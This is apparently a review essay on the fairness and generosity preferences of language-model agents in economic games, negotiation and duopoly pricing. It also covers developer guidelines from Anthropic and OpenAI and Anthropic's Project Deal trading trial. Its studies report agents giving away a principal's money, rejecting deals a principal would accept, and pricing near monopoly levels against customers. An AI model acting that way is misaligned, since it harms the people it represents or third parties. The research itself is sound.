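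The instructions may explain why o3-mini was so selfish in one experiment and so ready to pay in the other. Lu and colleagues told it to maximise its points, whereas Liu and colleagues asked it to rate its emotions before deciding. In a follow-up without the emotion ratings, both people and models punished less. Results from 18 games with one prompt don't show that o3-mini is self-interested in general.

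The most recent evidence comes from *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.6-Terra. In its scenarios, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure that each pirate values differently. Han and colleagues asked each model, in the role of one pirate, whether its share was acceptable or whether it would like to swap with another pirate, and compared the answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same scenarios.

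Most models judged shares more strictly than people did. A share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the total value to the pirate who gets it, and two looser standards allow a little less. When pirates saw only their own share and it met at least one of these standards, people found it acceptable 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33% of the time. An agent this strict could turn down deals that its principal would have taken. But pirates lost nothing by calling a share unacceptable, so these answers don't show how often a model would refuse a real offer.

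When a swap would help both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. A substantial minority of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. GPT-4o's high guilt weight would suggest the opposite for models in general.

Generosity varies so widely between models and tests that we can't assume a language model is kinder or more selfish than a person. The studies more consistently find that a model tends to give the same answer again and again, while people disagree with one another and weigh the cost. GPT-4o cooperated at almost any payoff, four models punished at almost any degree of unfairness, and the advanced models in *Fair Like Us?* almost never accepted a share that met only a looser standard. Most of the models in these studies are old, though, and only Han and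 colleagues tested one from 2026.

### Preferences by prompt

The easiest way to give a model a preference is to describe it. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) wrote one-sentence personas for four models. One persona cared only about fairness, another only about the players' total payoff, and another only about its own payoff. The models then chose between two divisions of money in each of six dictator games.

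Without a persona, Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards choices with the larger total payoff. When given a persona, all four models followed it almost perfectly. The main exception was a game in which only a spiteful option made the payoffs equal, and DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B didn't choose it when given the fair persona.

Lu and colleagues had much less success with personas in their sequential games. They told GPT-4o to act "as a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible. A self-interested player would defect whether the other player had cooperated or defected, but GPT-4o still returned cooperation almost every time, even though defecting would have earned it 5 to 45 points more. After a defection, it cooperated 34% of the time, compared with 2% without the persona.

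The difference probably comes from the task. A selfish dictator only has to find the larger of two numbers. In the sequential dilemma, the model must work out three separate moves and predict another player, and Lu and colleagues limited its answer to 20 characters, leaving no room for written reasoning. They acknowledge that more detailed prompts might work, but argue that these would spell out decision rules for each game instead of giving the model a preference it can apply anywhere. Such rules may be enough for a designer who needs an agent for one kind of negotiation.

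### Preferences by worked example

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters until it reproduces a set of example answers. Lu and colleagues used it to make two versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one Kantian with κ = 0.5. They generated prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs, solved each one under the chosen utility function, and wrote out the reasoning behind each answer. They trained each version on 400 of these examples.

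In one example, players earn 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 90 and the cooperator 34. The written reasoning assumes that 28% of other players cooperate after a cooperation and 11% after a defection, which are the average expectations of van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects. The expected payoff is then 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 for opening with cooperation and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for opening with defection. The self-interested answer is therefore to open with cooperation but always defect when moving second. A Kantian player also opens with cooperation, but answers cooperation with cooperation, because two players who did so would earn 81 each, whereas two who answered it with defection would average 62.

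Many dilemmas have the same solution under several preferences, so they would teach the model little about the intended preference. Lu and colleagues therefore drew 320 of the 400 examples from dilemmas where an agent with the intended preference chooses differently from altruistic and inequity-averse agents.

The table compares the two trained versions with GPT-4o under a persona prompt.

| | Prompted to be self-interested | Trained to be self-interested | Prompted to be Kantian | Trained to be Kantian |
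|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with cooperation | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Repays trust | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts 15 points when refusing leaves 10 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Training worked well for second movers in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it covered. The Kantian version returned cooperation only 32% of the time in the 45-point dilemma, where a Kantian concern counts against doing so, and 100% of the time in the other five. It overgeneralised in one of those five, where mutual cooperation gives each player 55 points and a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other player 10. A player who returns cooperation there gives up 35 points for only a small Kantian gain, so an agent with κ = 0.5 should defect.

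The self-interested version always opened with cooperation, although it should have defected given its own estimates of what others would do. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from their selection of examples, which included many dilemmas where opening with cooperation scores better. Against the people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, the habit would have done limited harm, raising the model's score in four of the six dilemmas, sometimes only slightly, and lowering it by 5 to 7 points in the other two.

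The training transferred badly to the other two games. The self-interested version repaid trust 55% of the time, when keeping everything always earns more. It also refused an offer of 15 points, and usually refused one of 25, even though refusing earned it only 10. These mistakes are surprising because it had just learned to compare payoffs. The Kantian version also refused low offers, although Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player accepts any offer.

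A designer could train a model on human answers instead of a formula. Han and colleagues trained two open models on the judgments of their human pirates. One model improved on questions about acceptable shares, but only by learning to give the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. The other model's accuracy fell by more than 40% on questions about swapping. Han and colleagues attribute these problems to the small size of the human dataset, not the method. Whatever the cause, a model that always gives the majority's answer would misrepresent every principal in the minority.

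### Driving dilemmas and duopoly prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the trained models on problems unlike those in their training, about self-driving cars that must either kill their passengers or run over a larger number of pedestrians. Both versions, like ordinary GPT-4o, always judged it moral to sacrifice the passengers. The models differed on which car they would buy, which they rated on a scale from 0 to 100. The human figures come from a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan.

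| Willingness to buy | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, riding with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| The same car, riding with a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Car that protects passengers, riding with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| The same car, riding with a coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The paper explains the drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer is in the car in both scenarios, so a self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers. The self-interested version rated that car at 0 or 1. Its training formula also counted only its own payoff, not its relatives' payoffs. The Kantian version's steady ratings are closer to what the training aimed for, though ordinary GPT-4o gave similar ratings without this training.

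In the pricing experiment, the agents' choices affect other people more directly. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm's agent sets a price in every round after seeing the recent history. If each firm sets its best price against the other's in a single round, both charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. One prompt told the agents to protect long-run profit, which tends to encourage high prices, and another reminded them that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices at the end of 300 rounds and the profit each firm would earn under the experiment's demand formula if both charged the average price.

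| Pair of agents | Price, long-run profit prompt | Profit per firm | Price, undercutting prompt | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 33.2 | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 31.1 | 1.48 | 22.4 |
| Kantian | 1.64 | 28.6 | 1.44 | 20.7 |

Kantian agents charged the least under both prompts, and under the undercutting prompt they charged less than the competitive price. Their low prices are good for customers and bad for the firms' owners. Ordinary GPT-4o, the most cooperative player in the laboratory games, came closest to a monopoly price. When two sellers cooperate on price, they are colluding against their customers, so an agent that is kind to its counterpart can harm people outside the game.

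Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with a Kantian preference, but their formula implies high ones. A Kantian firm considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5, two such firms setting prices for a single round would settle at about 1.71, well above the 1.47 of self-interested competitors. The formula gives no weight to customers, who aren't players. Training clearly changed how the agents set prices, but apparently not by giving them the intended preference.

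Fine-tuning on these games unintentionally raised the model's score on a test of resistance to requests for harmful content from 0.22 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that training on economic preferences doesn't reduce safety. It also shows that training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas can change behaviour unrelated to payoffs, so a change in pricing may not reflect a change in preference. The pricing results also come from about three runs per pair and prompt, too few to tell how much the averages would vary.

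### Preferences by reward

Designers can also train language models by reinforcement learning, as with the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and reward them for moral choices. Lu and colleagues cite *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi as earlier work on training language models towards cooperative moral behaviour. The choice of moral reward strongly affects what an agent learns to tolerate.

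In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A utilitarian reward could give the agent the two players' total. If the partner cooperates, the agent then gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting; if the partner defects, it gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. It therefore learns to cooperate with everyone, including partners who always defect. A duty-based reward could give the agent its own points, minus 3 if it defects on a partner who has just cooperated. If that partner cooperates again, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. After a partner defects, the agent still gets more by defecting. This agent cooperates only with partners who have just cooperated, which makes it much harder to exploit.

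*MoralReason* (2025) uses rewards to train language models on written moral dilemmas. Its training method, GRPO, has the model produce several answers to the same dilemma and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Over 150 training steps, models rewarded for utilitarian or duty-based choices shifted towards those choices on dilemmas unlike the ones in training. The duty-based model's agreement with utilitarian choices fell to 0.265 on the paper's scale, and its agreement with virtue ethics fell to 0.079. Training a model on virtue ethics was harder, possibly because what a good person would do is more difficult to score than total welfare or compliance with a rule.

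A model loses nothing by choosing the moral option in a written dilemma, whereas an agent in a market has points to lose. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoff. They had no special moral training, but the result suggests that anyone who trains a model on written dilemmas should also test it in situations where the moral choice lowers its payoff.

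### Rewording and exploitation

GPT-4o's behaviour after a defection depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. With a version of van Leeuwen and Alger's instructions that Lu and colleagues rewrote to suit a machine, GPT-4o cooperated with a defector 2% of the time. With the original instructions, written for people, it cooperated 95% of the time and lost an average of 11 points each time it did. An envy or guilt weight fitted to one set of answers would predict the other badly.

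Training reduces this dependence in some cases but not others. Lu and colleagues report that removing cues about the agent's identity had a limited effect. That is largely true of the self-interested version in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust game, the rate at which it repaid trust fell from 55% to 9%. The rate at which the Kantian version accepted the lowest ultimatum offer rose from 2% to 78%. Both changes brought the models closer to their intended preferences, so the cues seem to have interfered with what the models had learned. A principal who rewrites an agent's introduction could accidentally change how it bargains.

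In *Fair Like Us?*, Han and colleagues changed the story from pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees, and even told models to be generous or selfish, but most of the results stayed the same. Changing the question had a larger effect. The models whose reasoning they examined usually applied a standard of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered only their own gain when asked whether to swap, except when no one had reason to envy another's share. A shopping agent may therefore act differently when deciding whether an offer is fair than when deciding whether to look for a better one, though its owner may see no difference between the two.

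The evidence on exploitation is thin, because in the one-shot games no counterpart could learn an agent's weaknesses. Both trained versions of GPT-4o usually answered defection with defection, which protects them from the simplest kind of exploitation. Only the pricing experiment tested agents over many rounds. When a Kantian agent met a self-interested one under the long-run profit prompt, the Kantian agent settled on a price and rarely changed it. It charged 1.68 on average and its rival 1.66, which works out to profits of about 28.5 and 30.5 respectively. A rival designed to exploit that rigidity might earn more.

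### Motive or pattern of answers

Lu and colleagues call their fitted weights, including GPT-4o's guilt weight of 0.61, "pseudo-true values", meaning the numbers that best reproduce the observed choices if the formula is assumed to be right. They do not claim that the weights show what GPT-4o cares about. GPT-4o cooperates with cooperators and not with defectors, which also describes reciprocity. Their formula has no term for reciprocity, so the fitting procedure counts it as guilt.

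A game with different payoffs could distinguish between the two explanations. In all 18 games, a guilt weight of 0.56 or slightly more is enough for a player who is ahead to choose the equal outcome. The threshold would rise to 0.75 in a dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player 30, while defecting alone pays 90 and leaves the partner with 10. A player with a guilt weight of 0.61 should then defect, while a player with a fixed habit of returning cooperation would still cooperate.

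The trained models offer a rare check on the method, because their designers know which preferences they tried to install. Every weight should be zero in the self-interested version, but the fitted guilt weight was 0.22, close to the human average, and the Kantian weight (κ) was 0.17, higher than in ordinary GPT-4o. In the Kantian version, the fitted κ of 0.41 was near the target of 0.5, but the guilt weight was 0.44 instead of zero. Either the training missed its target or the fitting procedure finds preferences that aren't there. The strange refusals in the ultimatum game suggest that the training was at least partly at fault. Because the fitting procedure may also be at fault, a guilt weight of 0.2 in an unfamiliar model may not reflect a real aversion to guilt.

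Weights can still be useful if they predict behaviour in new situations, whatever produces them. Horton and colleagues tested this by finding, for each model, the mixture of personas that best reproduced human choices in the six dictator games, then using it to predict human choices in two-stage games. For GPT-4o, the mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with total payoff and 10% concerned with fairness. Across the four models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them.

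That is a real improvement, but an error of 0.094 still means that the predicted share of people choosing an option is typically off by about 31 percentage points. Also, a mixture that is right on average for a population could be wrong for each person in it, and an agent that acts for one person needs that person's preferences.

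## What people and developers say such agents should do

Weights fitted to a model's choices describe how it tends to treat others, but they don't establish how it should treat them. Researchers have asked members of the public what they consider appropriate when a language model decides for someone, and the companies that train models publish the behaviour they aim for.

### When a model divides the money

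In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) ran two experiments with 2,658 people and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used a method by the economists Krupka and Weber, in which participants rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. Participants earn a bonus if a randomly chosen rating matches the most common answer in their group. This measures what people think others approve of and gives them little reason to try to appear kind.

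In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of eleven ways in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the choice, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. In the second, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. A model stood in for the proposer, the responder or neither. The table shows average ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

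| Recipient's share of 10 | Person divides | Model divides | Person refuses person's offer | Person refuses model's offer | Model refuses person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.47 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
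| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.59 |

People rated the equal split highest whether a person or a model made the decision. But they rated a model's division significantly lower than a person's in eight of the eleven cases, those where the amount given was £0 to £7. The difference was clearest for selfish divisions. If we pick at random one rating of a model's selfish division and one of a person's, the chance that the model's is lower is about 16 percentage points greater than the chance that it is higher. For generous divisions, the difference is about 5 points.

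Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect more equal offers from a model. A formula that they take from Fehr and Schurtenberger helps to check this:

U = x − γ · (c* − c)² if c is below c*, and U = x otherwise

Here x is the agent's own payoff, c is what it gives, c* is what the norm requires, and γ is the weight the agent puts on falling short. With 10 to divide, a norm of 5 and a γ of 0.2, the agent gives 2.5. If people judged a model more harshly than a person for giving too little, its designer would have a reason to raise γ.

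People seem to penalise a model for selfishness about as much as they penalise a person, and to mark it down a little for deciding at all. Moving from an equal split to keeping £6 lowered a person's rating by 0.60 and a model's by 0.61. Keeping everything lowered them by 1.53 and 1.43, though the model's rating had less room to fall. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower when a model made it than when a person did, one of the largest such differences. This would fit participants' general attitudes, since 63% of the British participants said they trusted language models less than people, or not at all, to make accurate decisions.

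The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. They described the model itself as receiving the £10 and keeping whatever it didn't give away, although it was supposedly acting for someone. Participants may have doubted that a program had any use for the money. That could explain why nearly twice as many gave their highest rating to handing over all £10 when a model was dividing as when a person was, and why the gap between model and person faded once the recipient got £8 or more.

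### Refusing for a principal, and giving too much away

People objected less to a model that turns down offers. Their ratings of a model's refusals and a person's did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.17), although Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that a model's would seem less appropriate because people think of machines as tools and not as enforcers of norms. People rated a model's refusal of the very lowest offers about 0.1 lower, so a small difference remains possible, but on average they still rated a model's refusal of $3 or less as appropriate.

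This is some public support for designing an agent with an envy weight. On average, participants rated it appropriate to refuse offers below about $4 out of $10 and inappropriate to refuse higher ones. By the earlier threshold formula, an agent that refused every offer below 40% would need an envy weight of 2, far above the average of 0.16 in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. But participants didn't rate acceptances, so someone who thinks it fine to refuse $3 may think it equally fine to accept it, and a principal might well prefer that the agent accept.

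The other, stranger result is that people didn't find it more appropriate to refuse a low offer when a model made it, although they had disliked low offers from models in the dictator game. They did find it more appropriate to refuse a model's offers of $6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike an agent giving away its principal's money. If a model offers $8 of $10, the person it works for is left with $2, and observers may consider this unfair to her. On this reading, an agent should be neither stingy nor too generous. GPT-4o would be too generous by this standard, because it gave up more than it needed to in the chip-trading game.

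The second experiment's wording slightly supports this interpretation because it made clear that the principal got whatever the model kept. But participants rated the refusal, not the offer, and a refusal leaves the principal with nothing instead of $2. People may feel that turning down a generous person is rude, while turning down a program hurts nobody's feelings. They may also suspect that a very generous program has made a mistake.

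The effect is also limited, because people still considered it inappropriate to refuse $8 from a model. They gave that refusal an average rating of −0.41, compared with −0.56 for refusing $8 from a person. A better test would ask them to rate the model's offer itself and tell them explicitly what the principal loses.

### Endorsing a fair agent and buying one

Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged the agent as onlookers who didn't own it and wouldn't lose money through its generosity. Research on self-driving cars suggests that this matters. Niszczota and Antoniou summarise a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan as finding that people agree a car should sacrifice its driver if that saves more lives, but wouldn't want to own such a car.

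The size of this gap depends on who is in the car. In the ratings quoted in the previous section, people clearly preferred to buy the car that protects its passengers when they imagined riding with family, but only slightly when they imagined riding with a coworker.

Fair agents could face a similar problem. Because of the dilemma between owners, someone may endorse fairness in general and still buy the agent that bargains hardest. But losing $200 on a used car is far less serious than losing one's life, and some people would presumably accept a small loss to avoid treating others badly, though the car study doesn't show how many.

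Niszczota and Antoniou expect that people may disapprove of letting a language model make such decisions but delegate to it anyway, because it saves time and spares them an awkward conversation. This would reverse the pattern found with self-driving cars, where people approve of a machine they wouldn't buy. They did not test this. An experiment could ask people which agent everyone should use, and then have the same people choose one to bargain with their own money. Until someone does that, ratings of what agents should do are poor evidence of what customers will want.

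### Compromises between other people

Some agents have to serve several people at once. A household robot that cooks one meal for a family has no payoff of its own to protect, but it must decide whom to disappoint. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of choice by asking participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each drink.

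| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 |

A manager who wants the smallest gap in happiness between the guests serves drink 1, although both could be happier with drink 2. One who wants the highest total happiness serves drink 3, and one who wants to make a single guest as happy as possible serves drink 4. A manager who follows the rule called maximin serves drink 2, because it is best for whichever guest is worse off.

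In most of the examples, several rules favoured the same drink, so Gates and colleagues used a statistical model to separate them. Maximin described participants' choices best. Their choices also fit maximising the total and, to a lesser extent, reducing the gap. This counts somewhat against using inequity aversion in an agent that serves a group, since a strong enough dislike of gaps would lead the agent to choose drink 1. The formula that combines sympathy with equality does better. With equal weights, it picks drink 3 at r = 1 and drink 2 at r = −1.

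Participants' choices moved towards the highest total when Gates and colleagues told them that they were players in the task themselves. In tasks with several steps, participants protected the worst-off person over the whole task rather than at every step. A robot built on these preferences could therefore serve one child's least favourite meal on Monday if it made up for this later in the week.

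The experiment deliberately left out need, merit and past relationships, and it gave participants everyone's true enjoyment as a number. A real agent has to ask people how much they would enjoy each option, and under maximin a person can gain by understating their enjoyment. Suppose the same guest is the happier one with drinks 2 and 3. If this guest claims to enjoy drink 2 at 3 instead of 8, drink 3 becomes the maximin choice and the guest's actual enjoyment is 11. The results also don't transfer to negotiation, where an agent represents one principal and the other side has its own representative or speaks for itself.

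### What Anthropic says Claude owes the other side

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It uses the word "principal" more broadly than economists do, for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users are all principals. Claude should also weigh the interests of third parties, but they have no authority over it.

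In one of Anthropic's examples, a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". This rules out an agent that weights both parties' payoffs equally, as a mediator might. It is less clear whether an agent could still give guilt a small weight.

In the used-car experiment, any price between $18,000 and $22,000 benefited both sides. If Claude were selling the car and the buyer opened with $21,500, Claude could accept without lying, and the seller would get seven eighths of the gain. A considerate agent might accept, or it might hesitate if the buyer seemed confused about what cars cost. Anthropic doesn't specify in its negotiation example when Claude should accept such an offer, and says it generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting strict rules.

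Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness mostly leaves it to the principal to decide how generous Claude should be. It asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, including standards they haven't stated, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A seller who wants to go easy on the buyer can therefore have Claude negotiate generously. If she hasn't said what she wants, Claude should look for signs of it or ask her. This seems to leave little room for Claude to give up her money because the model itself tends toward equal splits.

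Anthropic sets a firmer limit on harm, saying that Claude should usually follow the operator when operators' and users' goals conflict, but not if this would significantly harm third parties. It's hard to say whether the prices in the duopoly experiment would count as significant harm, since each customer loses little but thousands may pay them.

Anthropic also spells out some protections for users that it doesn't spell out for the other side in a negotiation. Whatever an operator says, Claude should by default never manipulate users against their own interests by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or making threats, all of which are familiar bargaining tactics. Claude's duty to be honest already rules out inventing a rival buyer, whichever side it is talking to. But an agent could exploit a seller's real fear of being stuck with a car without saying anything false, and in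 the negotiation example only the vaguer duty to be considerate counts against that.

Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude owes other AI agents less than it owes people. It should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile. This amounts to reciprocity, which Anthropic does not make a condition of consideration for people. Another copy of Claude that negotiates for someone else counts as an ordinary outside party. Anthropic doesn't use this example to tell copies to cooperate with each other, though the Kantian argument about two self-driving cars of the same make might suggest that they should.

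### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes the conduct it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec, and issued a new version on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. A negotiation in which the principal hasn't mentioned fairness is one such situation.

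The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The other side in a negotiation is clearly affected, so care should extend to them. But the definition alone doesn't specify how much of the user's money a model may give up for the other side's sake.

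Social and professional norms can conflict, so the reference to norms doesn't settle this either. Participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's study considered an equal split most appropriate, even for a model acting for someone, but a professional negotiator would normally try to get the client more than half. The study used a dictator game with no market price or bargaining, so it is unclear which norm people would apply to the sale of a used car.

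Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A bargaining agent could do the same with fairness. It could tell the seller it represents that it plans to settle near the middle because she has described the buyer as a friend.

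Infobae also reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), notes that it was previously at root level, the highest in OpenAI's ranking of instructions. The change presumably gives users more say over which side effects to accept, including some that affect other people. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An agent would need that guidance when its principal's interests conflict with a counterparty's.

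Developers also set rules for their customers. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that from 12 November 2026, Anthropic requires customers to have a qualified person oversee decisions that affect people's finances, legal rights or livelihoods, and to tell those people that AI is involved. This protects someone whose loan application a Claude agent assesses. But the duty falls on the business that uses the agent, and the rules may not cover an ordinary haggle over a price.

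### How far ratings and rules predict conduct

Niszczota and Antoniou cite Krupka and Weber's finding that beliefs about what is appropriate predict people's choices. They also cite a repeated ultimatum game in which Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused generous offers less often when the offers came from an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou's own ratings would suggest the opposite. The two studies used different versions of the game, but a designer would still be unwise to predict refusals from ratings alone. The ratings also come only from the US and the UK, and attitudes to AI differ between countries.

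Written rules are good evidence of what a developer intends, but models may not follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI likewise acknowledges that current models do not yet fully reflect its new Spec. A counterparty also can't see what instructions the principal has given its agent, so a published promise of honesty is a weaker commitment than code that others can verify.

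Rules give outsiders a standard for judging a model, and some are easier to check than others. Anthropic says that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Honesty is fairly easy to test, because researchers can give an agent private facts and compare them with what it tells the other side. To test consideration, they could have the agent sell the same car to a well-informed buyer and a plainly confused one, and see whether it asks the confused buyer for a higher price.

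## Trials of agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

The agents in *Agentic Interactions* bargained over an imaginary car. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade things that people actually owned.

### Project Deal

Anthropic ran a marketplace for one week with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging service, without asking anyone for approval. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a participant the same snowboard he already owned. The participants then met to exchange the goods.

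At the same time, Anthropic ran three more versions of the market with the same people and belongings, and didn't tell participants which version was real or how the versions differed. In the real version and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The table shows how much better people did with Opus.

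| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of items that Opus sold in one mixed version and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price of the same item when selling, all versions | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying, all versions | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

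The average price was about $20 and the median was $12, so the price differences were modest but noticeable. The difference in the number of deals may matter more, because the average participant took part in fewer than six per version, so two extra deals are a large advantage.

Anthropic's most striking examples make the price gap between Opus and Haiku look wider than it usually was. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38, a difference about ten times the average. Opus sellers also got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect Anthropic estimates for the same item, so the two groups probably bought different things. Anthropic adds that even the figures adjusted for the item sold might overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities.

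### Unequal results that felt fair

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four versions and rated them. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's averaged 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 respondents who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results.

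Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The ratings did not reflect the inequality in prices, but this doesn't prove that people couldn't see it. Participants ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer the version in which they got the item they wanted, even at $2 more. The comparison was also too small to detect a moderate preference, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant.

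The average fairness score can also hide unfair deals. A deal that is very unfair to the buyer and one equally unfair to the seller average 4. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, Opus's advantage when selling would cancel out its advantage when buying. A marketplace that wants to know whether some customers have worse agents should therefore compare prices for similar goods, because satisfaction surveys could easily miss the difference.

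### Asking an agent to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a friendly agent, including one who explained that he was trading with coworkers and wanted people to think of him as nice. A different participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found an advantage of only about $1, which was not significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within the range of chance. Asking for aggression did not make an item significantly more likely to sell.

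This result is mildly encouraging for people who want a considerate agent, since they apparently lost little by not asking for a tough one. But participants chose their own instructions, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from aggression. Anthropic acknowledges that the result is somewhat at odds with *Agentic Interactions*, where the text of people's instructions explained much of the variation in outcomes. The setting may account for part of the difference, because the used-car participants wrote and tested their own instructions and the Project Deal volunteers did not.

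Project Deal was a pilot with a small, self-selected group of employees at Anthropic, which makes both models. They traded with colleagues and spent money the company had given them. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe a stronger model gets them better deals. The 186 deals were real, but the price gaps come from comparisons with the mixed versions, in which nobody handed anything over.

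### Warmth and dominance in a negotiation competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested people's instructions on a much larger scale. In their competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another 180,098 times. Some negotiations were over the price of a table or chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Others were over rental and employment contracts, where both sides can gain by giving way on the issues they care about less.

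GPT-4.5 scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. The same instructions could score highly on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions to check the scores.

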